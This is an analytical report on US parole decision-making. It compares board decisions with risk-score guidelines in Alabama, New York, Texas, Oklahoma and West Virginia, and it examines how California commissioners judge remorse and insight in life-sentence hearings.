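Alabama's board gave little weight to the risk score itself, apart from the guideline's cut-off, and released low-risk people only slightly more readily than others. The first two columns below come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Yearly Totals Parole Decision Outcomes & Guideline Conformance* (2020) and the third from the bureau's September 2025 report.

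| Risk level | Fiscal 2019 | October 2019 to July 2020 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 19% | 26% |
| Moderate | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| High | 21% | 12% | 18% |
| Very high | 12% | 16% | 3% |

Low-risk prisoners did not do clearly better before the board than moderate-risk prisoners in any of the three periods, and they did worse in the first two. In September 2025 the guideline suggested release for all 65 low-risk people considered for parole, but the board paroled 24 of them.

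The board's decisions varied more with offense severity and conduct. In the 2020 figures, the board paroled 26 percent of people whose offense scored low on severity and 11 percent of those whose offense scored high. It paroled 24 percent of those with no misconduct in the past year, 7 percent of those with only non-violent misconduct, and one of the 191 people with any violent incident. In fiscal 2025, it paroled 34 percent of people serving time for non-violent crimes and 11 percent of those serving time for violent ones.

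A likely explanation for the flat risk figures is that many low-risk prisoners are older people who committed serious crimes long ago. The tables don't break down risk by severity, so they can't confirm this. They do show that a low score was worth little to an applicant by itself. (Age was not worth much either. In fiscal 2025 the board considered four people aged 80 or over and refused them all.)

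### Pressure from the legislature

By 2024 the review of the guidelines, due every three years, was overdue. At an October meeting of the legislature's Joint Prison Oversight Committee, Representative Chris England told the board's chair, Leigh Gwathney, that the board was about two years late. "Fair enough," Gwathney replied. Hrynkiw reports that she also said she didn't know who had set the guidelines or why they had chosen those values. The bureau says the board considered a revision in February 2024 and voted for no change.

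The legislature then made part of the board's 2026 General Fund money depend on updating the guideline, through an amendment by Senator Clyde Chambliss, who leads the committee. Chambliss also proposed enlarging the board from three members to five and letting it choose its own chair, but that bill failed.

The condition required a new guideline but did not require the board to follow it. A board in that position can comply by following its guideline more often or by rewriting the guideline to better match its decisions.

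The board published a draft in May 2025. At a hearing that month, some lawmakers called the scoring data behind it "corrupted" (Willis, 2025, *New parole guidelines draw skepticism among Alabama lawmakers*), and Representative Jim Hill objected that it left out age, health and work release. Governor Kay Ivey did not reappoint Gwathney when her term ended that summer. Hal Nash, a former chief corrections deputy in a county sheriff's office, became chair the same week the board adopted the new guideline with small changes, so the draft was largely the work of the previous leadership.

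### The 2025 score sheet

The new sheet took effect on September 14, 2025, according to the Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Form ABPP-2* (2025). It kept the six categories and the points for actuarial risk but changed much of the rest.

| | 2020 sheet | 2025 sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the offense | low 0, moderate 1, high 2 | low 1, moderate 2, high 3, very high 4 |
| One violent incident in the past year | 2 | 3 |
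| Release suggested | 0 to 7 | 0 to 5 |
| Neutral | none | 6 to 8 |
| Refusal suggested | 8 or more | 9 or more |

Sex offenses and felonies that injured someone count as "very high," and any case with a victim counts at least as "high." Alabama Daily News reported that a violent incident was worth two points under the draft, but Hrynkiw reported three points under the adopted version.

The higher threshold for refusal doesn't give applicants more leeway, although Alabama Daily News also described it that way, because every applicant's severity score went up by at least one point. Someone with 8 points on the old sheet now has at least 9 if nothing else changes, and both totals suggest refusal. The threshold for release became much stricter. The new limit is 5 points, which corresponds to 4 or less on the old sheet, where the limit was 7.

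Two other changes work in opposite directions. The old sheet added two points for any opposition to release, even if other people supported it, while the new one treats mixed views more leniently than opposition alone, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Bureau of Pardons and Paroles board proposes scoring guideline changes* (2025). The old sheet gave no points to someone on a waiting list for a required program, but the draft replaced that exemption with three categories: completed, deficient and refused.

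A hypothetical man is serving a sentence for a robbery in which he injured the victim. His risk is moderate, his record for the past year is clean and he has finished his programs. His release plan still lacks a job, and everyone who writes to the board about him opposes his release.

| | 2020 sheet | 2025 sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Offense | 2 | 4 |
| Actuarial risk | 2 | 2 |
| Misconduct | 0 | 0 |
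| Programs | 0 | 0 |
| Release plan | 1 | 1 |
| Views of others | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7: release suggested** | **9: refusal suggested** |

The man and his risk score are the same on both sheets. Even if he were low-risk and had a complete release plan, he would have 6 points on the new sheet, which is neutral. A prisoner who injured someone and faces only opposition therefore can't get a suggestion of release with the lowest risk and a spotless year, except possibly through an education credit that the board added after public comment.

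### October 2025 to June 2026

In the first full month under the new sheet, the guideline suggested release for 6 percent of applicants, according to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Monthly Statistical Report* (2025) for October. The month before, under the old sheet, it had suggested release for 79 percent. The board made 2,214 decisions in the nine months to June 2026.

| | Fiscal 2025, old sheet | October 2025 to June 2026, new sheet |
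|---|---|---|
| Release suggested | 79% | 13% |
| Parole granted | 23% | 21% |
| Official agreement figure | 29% ("conformance") | 87% ("concurrence") |

The two agreement figures are not comparable because the first is a ratio of grants to suggested grants. But true agreement was at most 44 percent in fiscal 2025, so agreement did rise. Almost all of the increase came from the change in the guideline, as the suggested grant rate fell by 66 points and the actual grant rate by two. A board that denied everyone parole would have agreed with the old guideline in 21 percent of cases and could agree with the new one in as many as 87 percent, if a neutral score never counts as a disagreement.

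The direction of the remaining overrides depends on how the bureau counts neutral scores, which it doesn't explain. The subtraction used for the old sheet doesn't work here because it assumes that every case has a recommendation to release or to refuse. The June 2026 figures give a partial answer. The guideline suggested release for about 22 of 128 people, and the bureau published separate concurrence rates of 69 percent and 94 percent. The lower rate almost certainly applies to the suggested releases, which means that about 15 of the 22 got parole. The board granted parole to 30 people in all, so the other 15 came from the remaining 106. If all 106 counted as suggested refusals, the agreement rate for refusals would be about 86 percent, not 94. The October figures show the same mismatch. So the bureau apparently doesn't treat a neutral score as a suggested refusal, but it may either leave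 those cases out or count them as agreement whatever the board decides.

Only one finding about the direction of the board's departures from the guideline holds regardless of method. The board granted more paroles than the guideline suggested in each of the nine months, and at least 150 of its 455 grants went to people for whom the guideline had not suggested release. Some of these people had neutral scores and others had scores that suggested refusal, but the proportions are unknown. The board looked far harsher than its guideline under the old sheet and looks more lenient under the new one, although its grant rate is nearly identical.

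Between February and June 2025, the board granted parole in 15 to 18 percent of cases each month. The rate was around 30 percent from July to September, when Nash took over and the old sheet was still in use. It dropped to 17 percent in October and climbed back to 31 percent by May 2026. Members may have followed the stricter sheet at first, or the autumn's applicants may have been weaker candidates. The grant rate suggested by the sheet rose from 6 to 20 percent over the same months, which fits the second explanation better.

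### The case for the new sheet

The board defends the change by saying the old sheet gave too little weight to serious crime. The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines* (2025) calls the change "a small increase" that better accounts for sexual and violent offenses. It says the neutral band is for evenly balanced cases, which the board should decide based on the rest of the file and the hearing.

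The board had some reason to rewrite the guideline. The old sheet gave severity at most 2 of 19 points, and in September 2025 it suggested release for 23 of 37 high-risk prisoners, which many people would find surprising. State law also directs the board to save prison space for "the most violent and greatest risk offenders" and makes public safety its paramount duty. A guideline that members reject most of the time isn't guiding their decisions, and repeated overrides are a sensible reason to review the formula.

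But the change doubled the maximum points for severity and helped cut suggested releases by more than four-fifths, so "small" is a poor description. Overrides show what members prefer, which may differ from what would make the guideline a better predictor. If members were wrongly refusing parole to safe people, a guideline rewritten to fit their decisions would repeat the mistake.

Cam Ward, the bureau's director, argues instead that the prisoners have changed. Ward told Alabama Daily News that earlier reforms had already taken the "low-hanging fruit" out of the prisons and that the grant rate will not return to 50 percent. Ward put its natural level at 28 to 30 percent, more than twice the rate the new sheet suggests. Having more prisoners less suited to parole could well explain part of the long decline, but not a fall from 53 percent to 31 percent in one year or a rise from 8 percent to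 20 percent in another, because prison populations don't turn over that fast. The old guideline also scored this same population and still suggested release for four in five.

### The case against it

Advocacy groups objected mainly to counting offense severity. *Comment on Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles Rule No. 640-X-A-2* (Crowder, Fuqua and McKeithen, 2025), from the legal nonprofit Alabama Appleseed, cites federal figures showing that released property offenders are the most likely to be rearrested. It adds that none of the group's more than 25 clients with violent offenses has returned to prison. The federal figures are the better evidence, because clients who win release with a lawyer's help are not typical. Both points concern only the risk of reoffending, and the statute also lets the board count severity for its own sake. The new sheet's weakness is that it adds punishment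 and prediction into one total, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to a score of 9.

The same comment criticizes the conduct score for looking back only 12 months. A prisoner who killed another inmate and then spent a year in disciplinary segregation, with few chances to break a rule, scores 0, while one with a clean record for decades who is caught with an extra packet of ketchup scores 1. The board can also make people wait five years for another hearing, and good behavior in the first four years does not improve the score.

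Goellner (2025), in *Public Comment on Proposed Parole Guidelines*, written for the sentencing reform group FAMM, similarly notes that the draft adds points for bad marks but never subtracts any for good ones, so a person whose offense scores 4 has no way to offset those points. Applicants can also gain points for things outside their control. In 15 years, only two of Crowder and colleagues' clients secured a job before a hearing, and one had to turn it down because the parole conditions included a day program that doesn't allow full-time work.

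The neutral band drew the sharpest criticism. The ACLU of Alabama's *Proposed Regulation 640-X-A-2* (2025), a letter sent jointly with the Southern Poverty Law Center and two other groups, argued that a board with only two possible decisions has no use for a third recommendation, and that members would treat neutrality as "a blanket justification for denial." The later figures imply that members paroled some people with neutral scores, so they did not apply a blanket rule. But neither decision can override a neutral recommendation, so a wider band means fewer recorded departures. The groups asked for a presumptive guideline that the board could reject only by explaining why.

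### HB 86 and a third score sheet

The legislature did not go that far. England's bill, HB 86, became law on April 8, 2026 (BillTrack50, *AL HB86*, 2026). As introduced, it would have required the board to give "positive consideration" to the listed factors (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025). Under the final text, the Alabama Legislature's *HB86* (2026), the board "must give consideration" to a prisoner's work and education in prison and "may" consider a low risk of reoffending. So the guideline must include a risk assessment, but the board does not have to consider a favorable result when it decides a case.

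HB 86 also keeps the rule, already in the 2023 code, that the board must state its reasons, based on the guideline, and supply them on written request. The board keeps "complete discretion." A second law, enacted eight days later, also deals with the board's discretion and raises penalties for some parole violations (LegiScan, *AL SB254*, 2026).

The 2025 sheet lasted about a year. The Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Notice of Intended Action* (2026) proposed a new form to comply with the amended statute, and the board adopted it in July without changes. The form took effect on October 1, 2026, according to the board's *Certification of Administrative Rules Filed with the Legislative Services Agency* (2026). The 87 percent figure therefore describes a guideline that Alabama no longer uses, and agreement figures from fiscal 2027 onward will need a new baseline.

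### West Virginia

Wang found one other board, West Virginia's, that grants parole far less often than its guideline suggests. Its score sheet is much like Alabama's old one. The West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024) gives 1 to 3 points for severity and up to 5 for actuarial risk, adds points for recent misconduct and unfinished programs, and sorts people into a better group (1 to 8 points) and a worse one (9 to 16).

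One of its rules is harsher than anything in Alabama's 2020 sheet. A prisoner waiting for a place in a required program gets 4 points, and one who refuses the program gets 5. Someone convicted of a serious crime (3 points), with medium risk (2) and no misconduct, has 9 points while waiting for a place and 5 after finishing the program, a difference large enough to put them in a different group.

West Virginia's score sheet doesn't cover the release plan or other people's views of the release, and the board weighs the score together with an interview, according to the form. Members there could therefore have reasons for refusing parole that the guideline didn't count. That defense is weaker for Alabama's board, because its old sheet already included points for the crime, the release plan and any opposition, yet members refused most of the people who passed.

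## New York: low scores, the original crime and differences between commissioners

Alabama's score sheets combine the seriousness of the crime and the risk of reoffending into a single total. New York's law treats them separately and lets the board refuse parole on either ground, so the board's written decisions can show which one commissioners rely on when they deny parole to someone with a low risk score.

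### The 2011 amendment and COMPAS

New York's Board of Parole has up to 19 commissioners, who serve six-year terms. Panels of two or three interview people serving indeterminate sentences, such as 15 years to life. A panel that refuses parole can make the person wait up to two years for another interview.

New York law sets three conditions for release. There must be a reasonable probability that the person will obey the law, which is the usual forecast, and release must be compatible with the welfare of society. The third condition concerns the seriousness of the crime, a clause New York shares with five other states.

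In 2011 the legislature amended the law to make the board consider risk and rehabilitation. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) describes the change as an attempt to counter the board's tendency to focus on the crime that sent a person to prison. The board then adopted COMPAS, the commercial tool that New York also uses for people on probation. It rates each person low, medium or high on several scales, including violence, absconding (failing to report to a parole officer) and misconduct in prison.

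But the legislature left the three-part test in place and gave no weights to the factors that commissioners must consider. A state appeals court has since held that COMPAS "cannot mandate a particular result." New York therefore has a risk score but no release guideline, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate like Colorado's. Since 2017, a regulation has required a panel that denies release to someone with low scores to name the scale it is departing from and give a reason specific to that person. Courts have ordered new interviews in some cases where the panel gave only a stock phrase.

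### What commissioners wrote when they refused

Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, studied such refusals for the Vera Institute of Justice, a criminal justice research and advocacy group. They obtained 192 interview transcripts, dated 2009 to 2021, from the Parole Preparation Project, a nonprofit that helps people apply for parole. They dropped 12 transcripts with no decision, five that ended in parole, and seven denials based on the welfare of society, which were too few to analyze. That left 168 denials of 122 people, all serving life sentences.

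The researchers noted any mention of COMPAS scores, programs, letters of support and release plans in each transcript. They then classified each denial by which of the two remaining legal grounds the commissioners cited: the chance that the person would break the law, or the seriousness of the crime.

| Ground for denial | Share of 168 denials |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of the original crime only | 60% |
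| Both | 30% |
| Public safety only | 10% |

In 85 percent of the transcripts the person had a low risk score for violence and arrest, and in 1 percent a high one. The score was missing from 10 percent. Most people had a detailed release plan, and 92 percent had letters of support. On the scale for prison misconduct, however, 24 percent scored high and only 49 percent low.

Panels that departed from low scores mostly cited the crime. In February 2021, one panel acknowledged the low scores but said that "these factors must be weighed against the magnitude of your crime." It accepted that the person was unlikely to reoffend and denied parole anyway, as did the panels in the 60 percent of denials that cited only the crime. In the other 40 percent, panels contradicted the score, and in three-quarters of those cases they also cited the crime. A panel in September 2020 came closer to disputing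 the risk. It described the crime as a form of domestic violence and told the applicant, "you still come across as having an inflated opinion of yourself."

Heller and colleagues say their sample is not representative. The 85 percent is the share of refused people who had low scores, not the share of people with low scores whom the board refused. If nearly everyone serving life who reaches the board has a low score, then most of those granted parole have one too. Without a matching set of grants, the study can't show whether a low score helped. The 60 percent probably overstates how often the crime alone blocks parole for New York applicants in general, since people serving life have committed the most serious crimes.

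The codes also record the legal ground the panel cited, which may differ from what decided the case. Citing seriousness carries little legal risk. Applicants win only about 11 percent of appeals, often on a technicality such as a factor the panel forgot to mention, and those who win get a new interview.

### An estimate of what decisions by risk alone would have achieved

Laqueur and Copus built their own risk model and compared the board's results with what it could have achieved by releasing people strictly in order of predicted risk. They did not see the COMPAS scores or the reasons for the board's decisions.

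The researchers matched the board's online interview calendar, which lists the outcome of each hearing, with state arrest records. Between 2012 and 2015, 19,713 Black, Hispanic and white men had hearings. The researchers trained their model on the 4,168 who left prison on parole, using 91 facts about each man, such as his age, sentence, time served and past arrests. The model predicted any arrest, and any arrest for a violent felony, within three years.

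The method, called Super Learner, fits several statistical models to the same data and finds the weighted mix that predicts best. To test it, the researchers split the men into ten groups and predicted the arrests in each group with a model trained on the other nine. The AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for violent felonies. The predicted arrest rates were also close to the actual rates.

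The researchers then applied the model to the men whom the board had refused. The predicted risks of the refused and the released were quite similar. The board had refused many men with low predicted risk and released many with high predicted risk. If it had chosen mainly by risk, the two groups would have differed clearly.

Finally, they ranked everyone by predicted risk and calculated two alternatives for 2015. In the first, the board releases the same number of people but chooses those with the lowest predicted risk. In the second, it releases as many people as it can without raising the arrest rate among those released. For the last column, they assumed that the refused men were twice as likely to be arrested as the model predicted.

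| | Actual | Predictions correct | Refused men twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number released: any arrest | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Same number released: violent felony arrest | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Same arrest rates: share granted parole | 20% | 80% | 49% |

The bottom row holds the arrest rate constant, so releasing more people would still mean more arrests. Of every 100 applicants in 2015, the board released 20, and about 7 of them were arrested within three years. If it had released 80 with the same arrest rate, about 26 would have been arrested. Some of the additional arrests would have happened later anyway, because many applicants who are refused parole are released before long. The first alternative cuts arrests without releasing more people, so it is the stronger evidence that the board was not sorting people by risk.

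### Were the refused men riskier than they looked?

This assumes that a model trained on released men also works for men who were refused parole. The assumption could be wrong if commissioners notice something in an interview or file, such as a threat, that is missing from the researchers' data. Laqueur and Copus tested it in three ways.

First, they trained a second model to predict the board's own decisions and looked at 3,642 men who were refused parole and had another hearing by the end of 2015. If commissioners had seen something damning that the data lacked, these men should have been granted parole less often at the second hearing than the model predicted. They were granted it slightly more often, at 24 percent against a predicted 20 percent. This is the weakest of the tests because people can change between hearings, which are usually two years apart.

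The second test used 6,784 men whom the board had denied parole and who left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted their overall arrests well but underestimated violent arrests, predicting 9 percent when the actual figure was 11.7 percent, about 30 percent higher.

The third test used 2017, when the board's grant rate jumped to 31 percent and it released men it would probably have refused before. The model predicted that 15 percent of all the men released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 percent were. If the additional men accounted for the whole gap, their risk was about 50 percent higher than predicted. The predicted and actual arrest rates for violent felonies were both 3 percent.

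So the commissioners apparently had some information that was not in the model, but not nearly enough to explain their decisions. None of the tests supports an assumption as pessimistic as doubling the refused men's risk. The tests are less reassuring about the people in the Vera study, though, because the second test leaves out those the board can refuse indefinitely. Someone serving 25 years to life, for example, has no maximum term that can run out.

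The estimate also assumes that only risk matters. Laqueur and Copus concede that the law lets the board weigh other things, and they say their estimate is a judgment on the law as well as on the board. They also can't tell whether commissioners were bad at judging risk or cared more about something else.

They lean toward the second explanation because arrest rates after release differed by crime much more than the chances of parole did. Among the men released, about 1 percent of those serving time for second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12 percent of those serving time for third-degree burglary. Yet the two groups' chances of parole were almost the same, each three or four percentage points above other applicants' in a simple comparison. The board refused murderers about as often as burglars, which was far more often than the murderers' risk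 would justify. This could reflect a wish to punish or a fear of the headlines if a paroled murderer killed again.

### Whether seriousness is a legitimate ground

Critics of the board say the judge has already punished the crime. *Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied* (2024), from New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, points out that everyone who comes before the board has a minimum term that a court considered sufficient for the crime. In a later comment on draft parole rules, the Center (2025) called the board a "de facto resentencing body." Heller and colleagues also object that prisoners can't change their crime, so a refusal on that ground gives them nothing to work on before the next interview.

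The board's defenders can reply that the judge set a maximum as well as a minimum. On their reading, a sentence of 15 years to life means that 15 years might be enough and the board will decide whether it is. James Ferguson, a former commissioner, said in an interview that some members of the public feel that "the component of retribution has not been satisfied." If the board's job includes judging how much punishment a person deserves, refusing to release a low-risk murderer is not a mistake, and the gap that Laqueur and Copus measured arises partly because the board is following the law.

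The dispute is about what a minimum term means, and the text of the law favors the defenders. The legislature added risk assessment in 2011 but kept the clause about the seriousness of the crime. Reformers implicitly accept this reading, since their main bill, the Fair and Timely Parole Act, would delete that clause and require the board to release eligible people unless they pose a current and unreasonable risk. In May, Lau (2026) reported in *Parole reform inches closer as proponents push lawmakers* that parole reform was gaining momentum in the legislature.

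But the defense can justify only refusing safe people, not releasing dangerous ones, and Laqueur and Copus found that the board did both. It also fits poorly with repeated refusals. A commissioner who thinks 25 years is too little for a murder should have some idea of how much would be enough, yet panels set another interview in two years and may then cite the same crime again. Laqueur and Copus do suggest that the next panel might count a first refusal as extra punishment, which would help explain the 24 percent grant rate at second hearings.

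The board has proposed narrowing the role of the crime in decisions about people serving up to life for crimes they committed as minors. Under a 2025 draft rule, commissioners would give "great weight" to the characteristics of youth in these cases. The center supports the rule but wants the board to drop remorse and insight from its list of signs of maturity, because commissioners can't assess them objectively.

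Virginia's board also relies heavily on the crime, and it publishes its reasons in order of how often it gives them. According to the Virginia Parole Board's *Annual Consideration/Reason Statistics*, it considered 2,609 people in 2025 and granted parole to 32, or 1.2 percent. In August and September it considered 360 people and refused them all. (Some of the people it refused had no interest in parole, which is itself on the list of reasons.)

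The three most common reasons for refusing parole were the serious nature of the offense, the concern that release would diminish the seriousness of the crime, and the view that the person should serve more of the sentence. An extensive criminal record came fourth. A prior failure under supervision came fifth and was the first reason to include an explicit forecast of how the person would behave. A high risk score is not among the top ten. A low score appears only among the reasons for granting parole, where it ranks ninth, behind a stable release plan, a clean disciplinary record and a medical condition. The lists don't include counts, so they don't show how many of the 2,577 refusals cited the crime alone or how many of the people refused had low scores.

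### Who sits on the panel

New York's parole law hasn't changed much since 2011, but its grant rate has risen. The board granted parole to just under 20 percent of applicants from 2012 to 2015, 31 percent in 2017 and 44 percent in 2018, by Laqueur and Copus's count. Applicants in 2016 and 2017 looked almost identical on the 136 characteristics the researchers compared, but the board had changed. Governor Andrew Cuomo appointed six commissioners in June 2017 and declined to reappoint three others, after newspaper reports on racial gaps in parole decisions. The rule about explaining departures from COMPAS also dates from around then, so the appointments may not explain the whole increase.

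The rate later fell to 36 percent in 2021 and 33 percent in 2022, according to the Vera Institute of Justice. It has since recovered. Vera's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates* puts it at 45 percent for October 2025, when 296 people were granted release out of 662 scheduled appearances. But parole is no longer the most common way out of a New York prison. *New dashboard tracks shift in New York prison releases* (2026) reported in July that it has fallen behind conditional release, which comes after two-thirds of the maximum term for people with indeterminate sentences.

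New York doesn't publish how individual commissioners vote. The best evidence comes from an analysis that the Parole Preparation Project commissioned, which matched hearing schedules with outcomes for nearly 20,000 hearings between January 2018 and January 2020. *Vacancies and Zombie Commissioners Leave Opening for Parole Reform in New York* (Pinto, 2022) reports that panels that included Carol Shapiro, a social worker appointed in 2017, granted parole in more than 61 percent of the cases they decided. Panels that included Ellen Evans Alexander, a former prosecutor, did so in fewer than 41 percent.

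Chance can't produce a gap that large, because Shapiro's panels decided about 2,000 cases, and the random error in a percentage based on that many is only about one point. The true difference between the two commissioners is probably larger than 20 points, because each cast only one of two or three votes, and the analysis counts a case as a denial even when Shapiro voted for release and was outvoted.

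Whether the gap reflects the commissioners or their cases depends on how the board forms its panels. The corrections department says it selects them at random, which should even out the mix of cases. Shapiro suspects that the board's leadership chose some panels to influence the result, at least for notorious crimes, but can't prove it. Notorious cases are too few to explain a gap across thousands of hearings. Timing might explain some of it, since Shapiro left in 2019 and the grant rate changed during the period.

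Working conditions leave much to commissioners' personal judgment. They get the files, which can fill several boxes, a day before the interviews, and in some years each has handled about 1,000 cases. Shapiro told New York Focus in *‘It’s a Sham’* (2024) that new commissioners received sample decisions as a guide. This would pass on the board's habits, including how it writes about the crime. *New York Assembly Bill A00341* (2025) would require the board to report commissioners' voting rates.

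### Texas and Oklahoma, where boards publish votes

Texas's parole guideline gives each prisoner a level from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and recommends a range of approval rates for each level rather than a decision in each case. In fiscal 2025, panels approved parole in 40 percent of 68,694 cases, and the statewide approval rate at every level fell within the recommended range, according to the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines Annual Report FY 2025* (2026).

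Apart from the chair, individual members approved between 36 and 46 percent of their cases. The chair approved 74 percent, but only because she votes last on the "extraordinary" cases that need two-thirds of the full board. Voting stops once three members have said no, so she mostly sees people her colleagues have already approved. Case assignment also explains some of the spread among the others, since each of the seven offices serves nearby prisons and one handles most of the women. In five of the offices, members' overall rates were within four percentage points of each other.

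Similar totals can hide very different uses of the score, as the votes of two members in the Austin office show.

| Guideline level | Recommended range | Cases approved statewide | Ed Robertson | Richard Aiello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15–35% | 24% | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 25–40% | 28% | 36% | 31% |
| 4 | 30–45% | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| 5 | 35–50% | 41% | 36% | 43% |
| 6 | 45–70% | 53% | 41% | 55% |
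| 7 | 65–100% | 78% | 61% | 82% |
| **All levels** | | **40%** | **39%** | **46%** |

Aiello's approval rate rises steadily with the guideline level. Robertson's hardly changes between levels 2 and 6, so a prisoner's score made little difference to Robertson's vote below the top level. Their caseloads differ, because Robertson is a board member and Aiello a parole commissioner, and board members also vote on the extraordinary cases. But that doesn't explain Robertson's low rates at levels 6 and 7, since the other board members apart from the chair approved 47 to 60 percent at level 6 and 72 to 78 percent at level 7. Robertson's overall rate is almost the same as the state's. Texas sends members monthly figures comparing their own rates with the recommended ranges, which may help to keep the spread narrower than New York's.

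Oklahoma allows the clearest comparison between members because they all vote on the same cases. Parole there starts with a first-stage vote, and people with violent convictions who pass it get a fuller hearing and then need the governor's approval. In the Oklahoma Pardon and Parole Board's *Voting for May 2025*, the share of yes votes on 128 violent first-stage cases ranged from 13 percent for one member to 32 percent for the chairman, Kevin Buchanan. On the 81 non-violent cases, four of the five members voted yes between 30 and 35 percent of the time. This is the pattern one would expect if members differed mainly in how much weight they give to the crime. These figures cover only one month, however, and the gap was smaller in *Voting for June 2025*.

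Approval by Oklahoma's parole board takes three yes votes, however many of its five members attend. Ross (2026), in *Oklahoma parole rates drop when board member is absent*, found that the board advanced 8.8 percent of first-stage cases in April 2025, when Buchanan was away, compared with an average of 17.5 percent for the year. If each member independently voted yes in a quarter of cases, an absence would cause a similar proportional drop, because at least three of five members would agree about 10 percent of the time and at least three of four about 5 percent. Real votes aren't independent, and Buchanan was also the member most willing to advance violent cases the following month. Either way, Buchanan's absence roughly halved the chance of advancing for prisoners on that docket.

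## California and Washington: remorse and insight in hearings on long sentences

New York's board may refuse parole because of the crime alone. California's supreme court has barred its state's board from doing this, and Washington's legislature did the same for people serving long sentences for crimes they committed before they turned 18. In these cases, board members may refuse release only because of what the person is likely to do afterward. They still ask a great deal about the crime, and they often treat a poor account of it as evidence of danger.

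### A California life-sentence hearing

About a third of the people serving life sentences in the United States are in California prisons. Those eligible for parole get a first hearing a year before their minimum term ends. A commissioner appointed by the governor and a deputy commissioner, who is a civil servant, conduct the hearing. The prisoner has a lawyer. According to *Lifer Parole Process*, a guide from the state prison department (CDCR), a prosecutor from the county of the crime may ask clarifying questions and argue for or against release, and victims or their representatives may speak.

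California records and transcribes every hearing. The California Board of Parole Hearings' *Parole Suitability Hearing* (2021), a transcript from a women's prison, is 86 pages long. According to its index, about 19 pages are on the woman's life before the crime, 5 on the case itself, 10 on her years in prison and 15 on her plans for release. The panel explains its decision in the last 16.

The panel must decide whether the person currently poses an unreasonable risk of danger to society. It reviews the criminal record, conduct in prison, and what CDCR's *Information Considered at a Parole Suitability Hearing* calls "past and present attitude toward the crime." The file also contains a psychologist's risk rating, and the panel decides how much weight to give it. California regulations list nine signs that a person is suitable for release. One is remorse, which a prisoner can show by trying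 to repair the damage or by indicating that he "understands the nature and magnitude of the offense."

Under California law, panels shall "normally" grant parole at the first hearing, but most hearings end in refusal. After a refusal, the wait for another hearing is 15 years unless the panel chooses 10, 7, 5 or 3. CDCR's *What to Expect at a Parole Suitability Hearing* explains that prisoners can also ask the panel to refuse them without a hearing. Some do so to secure a shorter wait. In murder cases, the governor can reverse a panel's decision to grant parole.

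### How "lack of insight" ties an old crime to present risk

In *In re Rosenkrantz* (2002), the California Supreme Court let courts review parole refusals, but only to check that "some evidence" supported them. According to *The Perils of Parole Hearings* (Shammas, 2019), governors usually met that test by citing how terrible the crime was. Most people serving life had committed a violent crime, so this evidence was nearly always available.

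The court narrowed the test in *In re Lawrence* (2008), holding that the crime could justify a refusal only if something connected it to the prisoner's current dangerousness. The court said that a failure to attempt rehabilitation, or "a lack of insight or remorse," could provide that connection. The regulations don't mention insight, but the court held in *In re Shaputis* (2011) that insight counts because the regulations do mention remorse and attitude toward the crime.

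Panels reason roughly that if a man who killed someone in a rage 25 years ago still can't explain what set it off, he may not notice the rage building again. The old crime therefore remains evidence about him today. This is sensible for someone who has never thought about his temper or his drinking, but a panel can apply it to almost anyone, since nobody can fully explain a killing. A commissioner whom Shammas observed conceded that "there's no such thing as perfect insight" and then refused parole because the prisoner hadn't shown enough insight.

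Officials adopted the new reason quickly. Young and Chimowitz (2022), in *How parole boards judge remorse*, cite a count of governors' reversals. The governor mentioned lack of insight in 12 percent of reversals before the court first ruled on Shaputis's case, in 2008, and in 78 percent the year after. The governor's office had probably learned which reason the courts would accept, since prisoners' insight is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

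Who was governor seems to have mattered at least as much as the legal test. By Shammas's count, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger reversed about 75 percent of the board's grants between 2003 and 2010. Governor Jerry Brown, who took office in 2011, reversed about 20 percent of those for convicted murderers. The law allows such differences, and a state appeal court repeated in *In re Rogowski* (2025) that a governor may be "more stringent or cautious" than the board. The board also granted parole to more people, from 52 in 2000, when it had scheduled more than 2,100 hearings, to 902 in 2014. *Lawrence* contributed to this increase, but so did a federal court order to reduce prison crowding and new laws for people who had committed their crimes when young.

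### What commissioners count as remorse

Young and Chimowitz studied how commissioners decide that someone is remorseful. Young and a research assistant interviewed 10 commissioners and 15 deputies, about a third of those then in the job, mostly for one to two and a half hours each. Young and Chimowitz separately sorted the interviewees' comments on remorse and insight into themes, then worked through their differences. The interviews show what commissioners believe they do, but not how often each sign of remorse or insight changed a decision.

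Commissioners said they watched faces and posture but relied more on what prisoners said. Many began by comparing the prisoner's account with the official one. One prisoner recalled firing a single shot, but the autopsy had found two bullets, and the commissioner concluded that the prisoner couldn't face what he had done. Several commissioners also compared the current account with earlier transcripts, and took any changes as a sign of poor insight rather than forgetfulness.

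Board members also wanted detail about the crime. One man arrived with a thick binder of achievements, a four-year degree and several job offers. He had suffocated someone in an unusually brutal way, and each time the panel asked about it he said that he had "made a bad judgment." The panel refused him parole. A deputy commissioner insisted that the reason was how far his words were from what had happened, not his unwillingness to discuss the crime, which was his right.

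Other warning signs were not knowing the victim's name, criticizing the victim, and counting oneself among the people the crime had hurt. Commissioners wanted to hear that the crime came from something in the prisoner, such as an addiction or a temper, and that he had worked on it for many years. They had little patience for explanations based on an abusive childhood or a disability. They were suspicious of sudden religious conversions and of "buzzwords" that sounded coached.

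Some of the commissioners' inferences are hard to accept. A former gang member had covered his gang tattoos with a large cross and offered it as proof that he had left the gang. The commissioner counted it against him because prison rules forbid tattoos. Another man was proud that he had talked a fellow prisoner out of a stabbing. When commissioners asked whether he had told the staff, he said he was "not a rat," and one of them took this to mean he wouldn't call the police if he saw someone with a gun. That is a real concern, but informing can be dangerous in prison, and he had just described preventing violence.

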